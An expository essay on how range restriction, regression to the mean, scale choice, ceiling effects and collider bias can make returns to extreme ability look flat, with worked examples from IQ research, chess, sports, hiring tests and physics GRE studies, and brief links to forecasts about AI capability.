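# Range restriction and selection artifacts in estimates of the returns to extreme ability, in people and in AI systems

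## What a plateau in the returns to ability would mean

The threshold hypothesis is the claim that intelligence helps people succeed only up to a certain level. Most versions put that level at an IQ of 120, according to the psychologist Stewart-Williams, and some put it as low as 100, according to *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*. The average IQ is 100, and about 9% of people score above 120.

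Malcolm Gladwell made the best-known claim of a plateau in *Outliers* (2008). He wrote that above an IQ of about 120, "having additional IQ points doesn't seem to translate into any measurable real-world ..." Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, quote this passage alongside two later ones. The journalist David Brooks (2011) wrote that the 30 points between IQs of 120 and 150 add little measurable benefit to lifetime success. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and the science writer Robert Pool (2016) wrote that scientists have higher IQs than the general population, but that IQ and productivity do not correlate among scientists. Gladwell describes a curve that goes flat, and Brooks describes one that may still rise a little. Ericsson and Pool describe the lack of a correlation within a single profession, which could occur even if Gladwell and Brooks were both wrong.

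A plateau in the returns to human ability matters to AI forecasters because a limit on what intelligence can achieve might hold for machines too. In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018), the AI researcher François Chollet used the claim that more intelligence stops helping above some threshold to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cited research on people of high ability as evidence that the economic returns to AI will level off.

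### The returns curve and four questions about it

The returns curve plots the average outcome, such as earnings, patents or work done, for everyone at each level of ability. A plateau is a stretch of the curve where the average outcome does not rise with ability. Arguments about the threshold hypothesis often fail to separate four questions about this curve: how closely individuals follow it, how steeply it rises, whether it flattens, and whether ability causes the rise.

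The correlation, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely people follow a straight line. The slope is how much the average outcome changes per unit of ability. A common unit for ability is the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread: in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about 16% of people lie more than one SD above the mean, and on most IQ tests one SD is 15 points. When the returns curve is straight, one formula links the two quantities:

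correlation = slope × (SD of ability ÷ SD of the outcome)

Suppose that in two towns average earnings rise by €5,000 a year for every SD of ability, at every level of ability. In the first town, other factors such as luck, health and family scatter people's earnings around that average with an SD of €5,000, and the correlation between ability and earnings is 0.71. In the second town the scatter has an SD of €20,000 and the correlation is 0.24. Someone one SD above average in ability earns more than a person of average ability about 76% of the time in the first town and 57% of the time in the second. The returns to ability are still the same in both towns, and neither has a plateau.

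A weak correlation, or a list of exceptions, is poor evidence that returns diminish. Chollet pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126 and that James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, reported 124. Those cases show that people scatter widely around the curve, and they would occur in the second town too. Kording and Marinescu make a similar mistake when they note, under the heading of decreasing returns to individual intelligence, that intellect and achievement are "far from perfectly correlated", because an imperfect correlation is compatible with a curve of any shape.

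Whether the curve flattens depends on how its slope changes from one level of ability to the next. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, list the main possible shapes for financial outcomes: a straight line, gains that accelerate, gains that diminish or stop, and U-shaped or inverted-U curves. *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* points out that a monotonic curve, one that always rises, need not rise at a constant rate. Diminishing returns therefore differ from a plateau, because each increment of ability still adds something, though less than the one before.

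Real mechanisms can produce either. Kording and Marinescu build theirs around what they call effectors, the arms, shovels and machines that act on the physical world. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but once they work at their physical limits, further intelligence has nothing left to improve. In the production function they use, output *Y* depends on a physical input *P* and an intelligence input *I*, and with one convenient choice of parameters it reduces to

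*Y* = 2*PI* ÷ (*P* + *I*)

With *P* fixed at 1, output is 1 when *I* is 1, about 1.33 when *I* is 2, 1.6 when *I* is 4 and 1.78 when *I* is 8. It never reaches 2, however large *I* becomes, so the curve has no plateau in the strict sense, though in practice it gets very close to one. Doubling *P* doubles this limit.

Chance can limit returns as well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by the economist Noah Smith in his newsletter Noahpinion, argue that many tasks contain "irreducible error", a part of the outcome that nobody can predict, and that trained people already come close to the limit it sets. If they are right about a given task, the task itself causes the flat curve, and a better sample or test would not remove it.

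A returns curve compares different people, whereas a forecast about AI usually concerns what would happen if someone made a system more capable and changed nothing else. A rising curve may partly reflect causes other than ability, since able children may come from richer families and schools may treat them differently. A reader of Stewart-Williams's newsletter, relaying an objection by the writer Erik Hoel, noted that 95% of the participants in one study of gifted children had used some form of accelerated schooling. Their ability may have earned them that schooling, in which case it did cause part of their later success, but in a way that would not apply to an AI system. A flat curve also doesn't prove that ability has no effect. Kell and Wai note that researchers usually require a correlation before inferring a cause, so some conclude that ability plays no part when they find no correlation.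 But if the ablest people more often choose badly paid work they enjoy, average earnings can stay level even though ability would raise the earnings of anyone who sought higher pay.

### Scores, latent ability and regression to the mean

Nobody observes ability directly. A test score combines latent ability, the quality the test is meant to measure, with noise, such as a bad night's sleep, a lucky guess, or a familiar question. If someone scores far above average, noise has probably raised their score.

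Suppose that latent ability, on an IQ-like scale with a mean of 100, has an SD of 12 points and that the noise has an SD of 9. If the two are independent, scores have an SD of 15, because 12² + 9² = 15². Now take the children who score 145. Some have a latent ability of 145 and had neither good nor bad luck. Others have a latent ability of 129 and gained 16 points by luck. Luck of that size is only about a fifth as likely as no luck at all, but children at 129 outnumber children at 145 by roughly 60 to 1, so among those who score 145 the lucky 129s outnumber the true 145s by about 12 to 1. With normal distributions the average latent ability of the whole group works out at

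100 + (144 ÷ 225) × 45 ≈ 129

where 144 and 225 are the squares of 12 and 15. If the children take a second, equally noisy test, they will average about 129 on that as well.

This is regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme noisy score are on average less extreme on any other measure. The children have not become less able between the tests. Averaging over a large group does not remove the effect because, as *Regressive research* explains, errors do not cancel in a group that researchers selected on the score itself. The effect also occurs in reverse, so children picked for the highest scores on the second test will on average have less extreme scores on the first.

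Regression to the mean can make high ability look less useful than it is. Gwern makes this argument in *Genius Revisited Revisited* about Hunter College Elementary School, which admitted children with high IQ scores. A book about its former pupils suggested that the weak predictive value of IQ might explain their lack of world-class accomplishments. Gwern answers that the school tested children when they were extremely young, when scores are noisy, so many of them were probably less exceptional than their scores. Gwern also argues that there were too few pupils to expect a genius among them anyway.

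Noise does not automatically create a plateau, however. In the example above, if average earnings rise by €500 for each point of latent ability, they rise by €320 for each point of test score. The measured curve is shallower than the true one but still straight. It bends only if noise matters more at some levels than at others, for instance because the test is less reliable for very able people. Luck then makes up a larger part of higher scores, and the curve flattens at the top. *Regression to the mean can explain saturation of geomagnetic storms* explains, for a problem in physics, that errors in the variable on the horizontal axis bias the estimated relation, and that the response can seem to level off when this bias is nonlinear.

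### How units change the shape of a curve

The shape of a returns curve also depends on the scales of its two axes. Gladstone and Barrett report the savings of several thousand British people at age 46. A quarter had £500 or less, half had £6,000 or less, and three quarters had £28,000 or less. The table shows how much each step up in ability would seem to be worth if ability had three equally spaced levels, and everyone at the low level had £500, everyone at the middle level £6,000, and everyone at the high level £28,000. The real relation between ability and savings was far looser.

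| Scale for savings | Low | Middle | High | Gain from low to middle | Gain from middle to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 25th | 50th | 75th | 25 points | 25 points |
| Pounds | £500 | £6,000 | £28,000 | £5,500 | £22,000 |
| Ratio (logarithmic scale) | £500 | £6,000 | £28,000 | 12 times | 4.7 times |

The curve is straight in percentiles but accelerates in pounds, since the second step is worth four times the first. The same people show diminishing returns on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The right scale depends on the question. Percentiles suit questions about rank, pounds suit questions about total wealth, and a logarithmic scale suits questions about proportional growth.

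The horizontal axis raises the same difficulty. Moving from an IQ of 100 to 115 takes a person past about 34% of the population, while moving from 130 to 145 takes them past only about 2%. An outcome that rises steadily with each percentile of ability will therefore look almost flat above 130 when plotted against IQ points. IQ points aren't a natural unit either, because test makers choose the scale so that scores form a bell curve. In *It's Levels*, Downey observes that performance in many fields has a far longer upper tail than the bell curve people expect of ability, with levels of skill above the level that already looks superb.

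When earnings have a long tail, whether a plateau appears can depend on whether they are measured by rank or by amount. Suppose ten people at one level of ability each earn €60,000, which puts them at the 90th percentile in an imaginary country. At the next level up, nine people earn €58,000, at the 89th percentile, and the tenth earns €300,000, at the 99th. The average percentile is 90 at both levels, which looks like a plateau, but average earnings rise from €60,000 to €82,200. If extreme ability matters mainly because it occasionally leads to enormous success, an analysis of ranks will miss most of its effect.

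### Four artifacts that can flatten a curve

Even with sensible units, a study can find a plateau that its own design produced. This happens in four main ways, each with a possible counterpart in research on AI. Range restriction means that a sample varies less on some quality than the population the conclusion is about, which usually weakens correlations. Comparisons among frontier models, the most capable at a given time, may therefore understate the value of capability because those models are so alike. Collider bias is a false or distorted association between two qualities that arises when researchers study only cases selected on both, such as the staff of a firm that hires for talent or connections. It could also distort studies of AI at work, because some workers and tasks are more likely than others to be included.

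A ceiling effect occurs when a test or outcome measure cannot register differences above its maximum. When the leading models all score near 100% on a benchmark, we can't tell from those scores whether progress has slowed or the benchmark lacks harder questions. The fourth artifact comes from averaging the ability of people at each level of success instead of the success of people at each level of ability. Forecasters may make the same mistake when they start from the most successful people, or the most profitable uses of AI, and ask how much intelligence those required.

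## Samples that contain only the able

Range restriction weakens a correlation because ability cannot explain much of the difference in outcomes among people of similar ability. Ackerman (2013), in *Nonsense, common sense, and science of expert performance*, gives an extreme example. Having two legs helps a swimmer, but it has essentially no correlation with performance among people who have practised swimming for thousands of hours, because nearly all of them have two. Research on experts can underestimate the effect of intelligence in the same way, since professional physicists and chess masters have already passed a series of hurdles that stopped many less able people.

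### How truncation shrinks a correlation

To calculate the size of the effect, we can measure ability and the outcome in SDs of the whole population, so that both have an SD of 1. If the returns curve is straight, its slope then equals the population correlation, ρ. Each person's outcome is ρ times their ability, plus scatter from everything else. Variance is the square of the SD, and the variances of independent parts add up. The outcome's variance is 1 and ability contributes ρ², so the scatter contributes 1 − ρ².

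Now keep only the people above some level of ability, and let *u* be the SD of ability in this sample divided by its SD in the population. The slope stays at ρ, because removing people from one end of a straight line does not move the others. The scatter doesn't change either. But ability now contributes only ρ²*u*² to the variance of the outcome, so the outcome's SD falls to √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²). The correlation is still the slope times the SD of ability, divided by the SD of the outcome:

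*r* = ρ*u* ÷ √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²)

Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and the sample is the top 1% on ability. If ability is normally distributed, everyone in the sample is more than 2.33 SDs above the mean, and most are only just above that cutoff, so *u* is about 0.31. The correlation falls to about 0.18. Squaring the correlations shows that ability explains 25% of the variance in the outcome in the population and 3% in the sample. Yet the slope is still 0.5, so an extra SD of ability goes with the same increase in the outcome in this group as anywhere else.

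The slope does become harder to measure. In a sample of 100 people from the top 1%, an estimated slope of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 1.05, which includes both no returns and returns twice as steep. Matching the precision of a sample from the general population takes about ten times as many people. Ackerman calculates that if intelligence explained 10% of the variation among elite chess players, a study would need at least 76 of them for an 80% chance of detecting it. At the 3% in this example, a study would need about 250 people. Many studies of experts are far smaller, so they would usually find no significant correlation even if returns never diminished.

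### Samples chosen by success

Many elite samples consist of people selected for their achievements rather than their test scores. If the sample is the top 1% on the outcome, the correlation is again 0.18, because the formula treats the two variables alike. The slope, however, drops sharply to about 0.06. The slope of the best-fitting line is the correlation times the SD of the outcome, divided by the SD of ability, or 0.18 × 0.31 ÷ 0.88. The outcome now has an SD of only 0.31, while ability keeps an SD of 0.88 because people of quite varied ability reach the top.

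The table gives the results for other cut-offs, with ρ at 0.5 throughout. Here *u* refers to whichever variable did the selecting.

| Sample | *u* | Correlation | Slope if selected on ability | Slope if selected on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
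| Top 0.01% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The slope shrinks because ability has already had most of its effect on who enters the sample. In this example, a person 2 SDs above average in ability has a 6.3% chance of reaching the top 1% on the outcome, while a person of average ability has a 0.36% chance, about one-seventeenth as large. But the people of average ability who reach the top 1% must have had a great deal of luck or some other advantage. They average 2.59 SDs above the mean on the outcome, against 2.70 for the higher-ability group. A researcher who studied only the top 1% would find that 2 SDs of ability add about 0.1 SD to the outcome, when in the population they add a full SD.

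Whether a sample can reveal a plateau therefore depends on how its members were selected. If researchers pick people for high ability and then follow them, the slope among them is a fair estimate of the returns curve at that level, and a large enough sample could reveal a real plateau. If they pick people who have already succeeded, they will find a nearly flat line whether or not the curve flattens. Ericsson and Pool claim that IQ and productivity do not correlate among scientists, but a sample of scientists is closer to the second kind, since people become and remain professional scientists partly by succeeding at science. The lack of correlation is compatible with a plateau, but selection on success would produce roughly the same result if the returns curve were a straight line.

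Even selection on ability does not always preserve the slope. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, note that the slope is preserved if the selectors used the measured predictor itself, or if the measure contains no error. If a school admits children on one noisy test and a researcher then relates a different noisy test to their later success, neither condition holds and the slope will be too shallow.

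### Samples that miss the very top

A sample of experts can also lack the most extreme experts, which Kell and Wai call right-tail range restriction. They argue that many studies contain too few people from the highest percentiles of the trait, too few of the very best performers, or both. If the ablest tenth are removed from the top 1% on ability in the example above, the ratio *u* falls from 0.31 to 0.20, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.11 instead of 0.18.

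One of their illustrations comes from chess, where the Elo rating measures skill from results against other players. An average player has about 1,500 points and a grandmaster more than 2,500. Grabner, Stern and Neubauer (2007) studied 90 players with ratings from 1,311 to 2,387. That range includes masters, but its top is about 400 points below the world's top ten, who averaged 2,789 in 2019. Following people for too short a time can also restrict the range. Another study followed American football players for four seasons, about the length of an average career, but the ten greatest players in one ranking played for an average of 15 years.

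Kell and Wai reanalysed two sets of data to show what wider samples reveal. In one, they compared successful people with even more successful people, using the university each had attended as a rough sign of ability. About 21% of members of the US House of Representatives had attended an elite institution other than Harvard, compared with 41% of senators. The figure was 34% among people worth at least $30 million and 43% among billionaires. This is weak evidence about the returns to ability, because university admission also reflects family background and because Kell and Wai grouped people by success and then compared their ability.

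Their other reanalysis is more useful because it starts with people's ability and looks at what they later achieved. It uses data from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project that tested gifted children and followed them into adulthood. Of those in the top 1% of ability, 24% earned a doctorate and 5.4% a patent. In the top 0.5%, the figures were 31% and 12.6%, and in the top 0.01%, they were 44% and 15%. The top 0.01% also had the least time to earn them, since they were about 38 when researchers counted their achievements, while the top 1% group were about 53.

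Not every outcome rose across all three groups. The share with a peer-reviewed publication went from 21% to 32% and then back to 24%, and the share with a grant from the US National Institutes of Health was about 3% in each group. The youth of the ablest group may explain part of this, and 3% of its 320 people is only about ten. Still, these two outcomes don't support the idea that returns continue above the top 0.5%. Doctorates alone rose steadily, but when Kell and Wai counted master's degrees together with doctorates, the figures became 61%, 73% and 63%.

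### Chess players and athletes

Chess allows a direct comparison between restricted and unrestricted records. Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014), in *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, compared the database of the international federation, FIDE, with that of the German federation. Each held about 120,000 players in 2008. FIDE at first recorded only players rated above 2,200, then lowered the limit to 2,000 in the 1990s and later to about 1,500. The German federation records all its members, including beginners. The two distributions of ratings overlapped only between the best players in the German database and the weakest in FIDE's.

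FIDE's entry requirement selects on rating, which is the outcome here, so it changes the curve of skill against age as the calculation would suggest. FIDE players entered the records at around age 10 with a rating of about 1,900 and improved slowly, while German players entered as novices and improved much faster. Some of that difference is real, because beginners in most skills learn faster than experts, and only the German records include the beginners' years. A researcher with only the FIDE data would miss the steep part of the curve, along with everyone who gave up before reaching the required rating.

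Leaving out dropouts can change how researchers explain differences between players, as well as the slopes they estimate. Studies of FIDE records regularly found differences between men and women in how they acquire skill. Studies of the German and US national records also found gaps in ratings, but differences in how many men and women take up the game and how many drop out could explain them. Vaci and colleagues are less convincing about the age at which players peak. They suggest that restriction influenced a FIDE-based estimate of 43, well above the earlier figure of about 35, but in their own comparison average ratings peak at 39 in both databases.

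The formula used for intelligence also applies to the claim that practice stops mattering among the best athletes. *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016) pooled 34 studies, with 2,765 athletes, of deliberate practice, meaning activities designed specifically to improve performance. Deliberate practice explained 18% of the variance in performance overall (a correlation of 0.43), 19% among adults who competed at state level or below, and 29% in samples that mixed these athletes with elite ones. In samples of elite athletes alone, it explained 1% (a correlation of 0.11).

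Macnamara and colleagues concluded that practice may not contribute to differences in performance at the highest levels of skill. Selection on performance could produce much of the drop in the correlation from 0.43 to 0.11 among elite athletes. To produce all of it, selection would have to reduce the SD of performance to about 23% of its usual value, as narrow as the top 0.01% of a normal distribution. The elite category wasn't obviously that narrow, since it ran from national competitors to Olympic champions. However, the elite estimate rests on only six results from 228 people, and its reported *p*-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. Macnamara and colleagues also left out one result because its correlation was an impossible 1.15, and including it would have raised the estimate to 0.28.

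In two of the underlying studies, the more successful athletes had practiced less on average. Olympic gold medallists in field hockey had accumulated an average of 3,556 hours of deliberate practice, compared with 4,118 for players in their country's top four divisions who had no international success. A study of swimmers found a similar gap. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the differences are real, truncation on one variable can't explain them, because it shrinks a positive correlation without reversing it. Selection on two qualities at once could explain them, because it can reverse the correlation.

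### Thorndike's correction

If truncation shrinks a correlation by a known amount, it should be possible to undo the shrinkage. The psychologist Robert Thorndike set out methods for this in a 1949 book on personnel selection. The simplest version solves the formula above for ρ. With *U* standing for 1 ÷ *u*, the population's SD divided by the sample's,

ρ = *rU* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²)

When *r* is 0.18 and *U* is 3.2, the correction gives the original 0.5. Ackerman complained in 2013 that studies of deliberate practice had never reported such a correction, even when they tested the intellectual abilities of students at highly selective universities.

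The correction assumes that the returns curve is a straight line, that the scatter around it is the same at every level of ability, and that the researcher knows the spread of ability in the population. Small departures from these assumptions have little effect on the estimate when the sample covers most of the range, but they can make it badly wrong in the far tail, where *U* is large.

The assumption of a straight line is the most troublesome of these for anyone studying plateaus, because the correction extends the relationship found in the sample to the whole population. Suppose the curve rises steadily up to the 99th percentile and is flat above it. In a sample from the top 1%, the correlation is zero, and the corrected correlation is also zero, which wrongly implies that ability makes no difference at any level. If the curve instead gets steeper near the top, the correction will exaggerate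 the value of ability for everyone else. A researcher therefore cannot use the correction to find out whether the curve bends.

Uneven scatter also distorts the correction, and is likely wherever outcomes such as earnings vary most among the ablest. If the slope is 0.5 everywhere but the scatter is twice as wide in the top 1%, the observed correlation there is about 0.09, and the correction raises it only to 0.28. Errors in the assumed spread matter as much. A researcher who observed 0.18 and believed that *U* was 2 rather than 3.2 would get 0.34. If the sample is the top 1% on the outcome, the correction must use the spread of the outcome, because using the spread of ability would give 0.20.

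Correcting the correlation also increases its sampling error. In a sample of 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.36. Correction with a *U* of 3.2 widens the interval to between −0.06 and 0.78. The slope in the original units is usually better to report, because it needs no correction for direct selection on ability and reporting it requires no claim about people outside the sample.

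### The dispute over hiring tests

Correction can also go too far. For decades the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in a 2022 analysis, which they restate in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). They argued that researchers had been using the wrong *U* in Thorndike's formula, and did not question the formula itself.

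In a predictive study, a firm tests applicants and later measures the performance of those it hired. Researchers can measure the range restriction, which is often large, by comparing the spread of scores among applicants and employees. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already do the job, and nobody knows how the applicants would have scored. Meta-analyses, which combine many studies, applied the average restriction from predictive studies to every study, although about 80% were concurrent.

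Sackett and colleagues argue that range restriction in concurrent studies is usually small, because firms rarely used the test being studied to hire those employees. The earlier expression for the SD of the outcome shows why, if we replace the outcome with the test and ability with the firm's real hiring criterion. Suppose a firm hires the best tenth of applicants on an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test. The employees' test scores still have an SD of √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.17), or about 89% of the applicants'. If the interview and test correlate at 0.9, the figure falls to 57%. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction without good evidence of the restriction.

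Oh and colleagues reply that range restriction may have occurred even in studies that lack information about it. They cite average *u* values of around 0.70 for cognitive tests, compared with about 0.90 for personality measures. They also cite older meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar correlations, which would be odd if one design restricted the range much more than the other. They propose estimating the applicants' spread from national norms, reduced by about 10% because applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce. Correcting the revised estimate of 0.31 with their *u* of 0.70 would raise it to roughly 0.42.

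It is hard to get a *u* of 0.70 from hiring alone. A firm that takes the best tenth of applicants would need a hiring criterion that correlates at nearly 0.8 with the test. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points to other sources of restriction. People drift towards jobs whose complexity suits their ability, and employers select on education and interviews, both of which are related to ability. The employees in an occupation can therefore be similar in ability even if none of them ever took a test. Sackett and colleagues accept that restriction can be substantial in some concurrent studies, but consider it implausible that the average study in these meta-analyses met the conditions for it.

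Newer data have lowered the estimate further. Griebe and colleagues (2022) pooled 113 studies from this century and found an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after. The later journal article, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), reports a corrected figure of 0.22. Griebe and colleagues suggest that the decline is partly real, because manufacturing jobs dominated the older data and employers now also judge people on teamwork and other qualities that depend less on cognitive ability. Six critics, including Oh and Kulikowski, defended the tests again in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

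Some of the disagreement is about which population the estimate should describe. An employer wants to know how well a test separates the people who apply, so any sorting before they applied doesn't matter. A claim about the returns to ability in general covers everyone, including people who never considered the job, so Kulikowski's sorting does hide part of the effect. Either way, a correlation alone doesn't show whether returns flatten at the top.

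## Elite groups chosen on more than one quality

Many institutions select people on more than one quality. Universities weigh test scores against research experience, and basketball teams weigh height against skill, so a candidate who is weak in one can get in by being strong in the other. Among those who get in, the two qualities tend to be negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated in the population. This is called collider bias because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from both qualities collide at selection. It can make a helpful quality look harmful.

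### How adding two qualities creates a trade-off

Suppose that talent and diligence are unrelated, that both follow a bell curve, and that a school admits the top 1% of applicants on the sum of the two. If we measure each quality in standard deviations (SDs), the sum has an SD of √2, or about 1.41, so the cutoff is 2.33 × 1.41, or about 3.29. An applicant whose talent is 1 SD above average therefore needs diligence at least 2.29 SDs above average, while one whose talent is 3 SDs above average needs only 0.29. As a result, the school's most talented students will on average be its least diligent, even though the school has no preference for talented but idle applicants.

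The strength of the trade-off is easiest to calculate from the sum of the two qualities and the difference between them. If the qualities correlate at ρ in the population, the sum has a variance of 2(1 + ρ), the difference has a variance of 2(1 − ρ), and the two are independent. Selection on the sum multiplies its variance by *u*², where *u* is again the SD in the selected group divided by the SD in the population. It leaves the difference alone. The correlation between the qualities is the variance of the sum minus the variance of the difference, divided by the total of those variances. Among the people selected, this gives

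*r* = [*u*²(1 + ρ) − (1 − ρ)] ÷ [*u*²(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ)]

For the top 1%, *u*² is about 0.097. Qualities that are unrelated in the population therefore correlate at −0.82 in this group, and those that correlate at 0.5 in the population correlate at −0.55 in the group.

| Group selected on the sum | Unrelated in the population | Correlation of 0.5 in the population | Correlation of 0.8 in the population |
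|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Top 50% | −0.47 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Top 10% | −0.71 | −0.33 | 0.21 |
| Top 1% | −0.82 | −0.55 | −0.07 |
| Top 0.01% | −0.90 | −0.73 | −0.36 |

The trade-off arises because one quality can compensate for the other. If the school instead set a separate minimum for each, talented applicants would need as much diligence as anyone else, and if talent and diligence were unrelated among applicants, they would stay unrelated among those admitted.

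Collider bias also changes the returns curve. Suppose that later success is the sum of talent, diligence and luck, so that each SD of talent adds one unit of success in the population. If a school admits the top 1% on talent plus diligence, each SD of talent among its students is associated with only 0.18 more units of success, because the more talented students are less diligent. If the school overvalues talent by counting it twice, the curve can slope down. When the admitted group is so narrow that twice talent plus diligence is nearly constant, each extra SD of talent comes with about two fewer SDs of diligence, so success falls by about one unit. The slope among people chosen for high ability is a fair estimate of the returns curve only if the selectors did not let other useful qualities make up for lower ability.

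### Height in professional basketball

Height helps people become professional basketball players, but SCORE Network's *Berkson's Bias* (2026), a teaching module, uses NBA data in which height correlates negatively with offensive rating, a measure of scoring efficiency. A short man needs exceptional skill to reach the NBA, while a very tall man can get there with less. Nylon Calculus' *More on the NBA Draft and why the tallest men can't dribble* (2017) simulates 20,000 prospects whose height and skill are unrelated overall but negatively correlated among those teams choose for both qualities. Banack (2023) uses height and speed in the NBA to teach epidemiologists about the same bias. Part of the correlation in the real data may arise because tall and short players do different jobs on the court.

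Selection can also hide the value of a quality without reversing it. Scientific American's *What Predicts NBA Success?* describes a study in which arm span and agility predicted how early teams drafted a player, but did not distinguish productive players from unproductive ones after controlling for earlier performance. We would expect this result if teams had given physique about the right weight, because players with poorer physiques would have made up for it in other ways. Borgen (2019) argued in *Collider bias (aka sample selection bias) in observational studies* that, for a similar reason, research on elite women athletes probably underestimates the effect of naturally high levels of hormones such as testosterone.

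### Test scores and doctorates in physics

The same problem affects research on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), standardised tests for applicants to American graduate schools. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated 100,000 students whose GRE scores and research experience were unrelated. Each quality explained a quarter of the variance in later performance, and chance explained the other half. The simulated graduate schools admitted 23% of the students under various rules. In another simulation, of a million students, Small admitted everyone and then selected the best performers.

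| Simulated group | Correlation of score with experience | Correlation of score with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Admitted, with score and experience weighted correctly | −0.53 | 0.22 |
| Lower half of that group | −0.93 | 0.02 |
| Admitted, with score counted double | −0.54 | 0.03 |
| Lower half of that group | −0.95 | −0.30 |
| Admitted by a separate minimum for each | 0.00 | 0.36 |
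| Top 1% on performance itself | −0.16 | 0.20 |

The lower halves represent less selective universities, whose students vary little in overall quality. When the simulated admissions committees overvalued the GRE, students with higher scores did worse at these universities, even though a higher score raised every student's expected performance.

In 2019 the physicist Casey Miller and colleagues concluded from student records that GRE scores fail to predict who completes a physics doctorate. Their statistical model included undergraduate grades, three GRE scores, demographic details and which of three ranking tiers the student's doctoral programme was in. Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, objected to including the tier. A student with low scores who gets into a highly ranked programme probably has unusually good research experience or letters of recommendation.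 Comparisons within a tier therefore match low scorers with otherwise strong applications against high scorers with weaker ones. Weissman compares this to the decathlon. Performances in the long jump and the hurdles are probably positively correlated in the general population but strongly negatively correlated among Olympic decathletes.

Removing the tier would still leave some bias, because everyone in the data had already been admitted to a programme. Weissman calculates that if programmes admitted the better half of applicants on an equal mix of test scores and other qualities, and the two were unrelated among applicants, they would correlate at −0.47 among those admitted, the same figure as in the table of selected groups above.

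Whether the model should include programme rank depends on why students in highly ranked programmes finish more often. If these programmes make it easier to finish, by funding or supervising students better, the model should include rank. Otherwise, the estimated effect of the GRE will include some of the programme's effect. If they attract students who were already more likely to finish, including rank hides part of the value of the scores. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues defended the first view in *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access…"* (2020) and fitted a new model without rank tiers. The estimated effect of the physics GRE barely changed, from 0.005 to 0.0058 per percentile point on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.0031.

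That result does not settle the matter, because the new model measured each student's score relative to the average in their own programme. It therefore still compared students within programmes, which are narrower groups than tiers. Weissman raised this objection, and it seems correct. Miller and colleagues also described range restriction as a minor issue for the quantitative test, but the middle half of their sample spanned only 10 percentile points, compared with 22 for the middle half of all physicists who took the test.

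Part of Weissman's case doesn't depend on collider bias. Miller's model included the quantitative and physics tests separately, although their scores correlate at 0.55. Weissman compares this to predicting people's height from the sizes of their left and right shoes. Either size looks unnecessary when the other is included, but dropping both would make the prediction much worse. Weissman calculates that the combined effect of the two tests is 4.5 standard errors from zero, and that the odds of finishing were about 2.1 times as high for American students at the 90th percentile of combined scores as for those at the 10th. *Comment on "Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions…"* (Weissman, 2023) cites his own later reanalysis, which raised this to a factor of three or more.

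Programmes that ignore the GRE when admitting students provide a cleaner test, because high scores cannot have made up for weaknesses elsewhere in their applications. Weissman describes one such study from 1993, of 138 psychology students, in which GRE scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in quantitative methods. Another, of 32 students in less quantitative fields, found no significant relationship but was too small to rule one out. The GRE probably predicts performance in quantitative subjects, but nobody knows how well the applicants rejected by physics programmes would have done.

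### Child stars and adult stars

The review *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) combined 19 datasets with 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, chess players and opera composers. It reported that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are nearly 90% different people, and that among the highest-performing adults, peak performance correlates negatively with early performance. If early performance is a sign of ability, the second finding suggests that the returns curve turns down at the top.

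The 90% figure is the share of people who were stars at only one age, out of everyone who was a star at either age. Among athletes, 82% of international juniors did not compete internationally as seniors, and 72% of international seniors had not done so as juniors. About 13% of the combined group competed internationally at both ages, so nearly 90% did so at only one.

The computer scientist Alex Dimakis criticised the review for neglecting base rates, since young stars are far outnumbered by everyone else. The review reports that the odds of reaching senior international level were 49 times higher for junior internationals than for other athletes. If 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes compete internationally as juniors, and 18% of them reach senior level, that makes 180 people. An odds ratio of 49 then implies a success rate of about 0.44% among the other 99,000, or roughly 440 people. In this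 example, most senior internationals were not junior internationals, and only 12.5% of those who competed internationally at either level did so at both, even though early success greatly improved an athlete's chances. Similarly, if two normally distributed measures had a strong correlation of 0.65, 87% of the people in the top 1% on either measure would not be in the top 1% on both.

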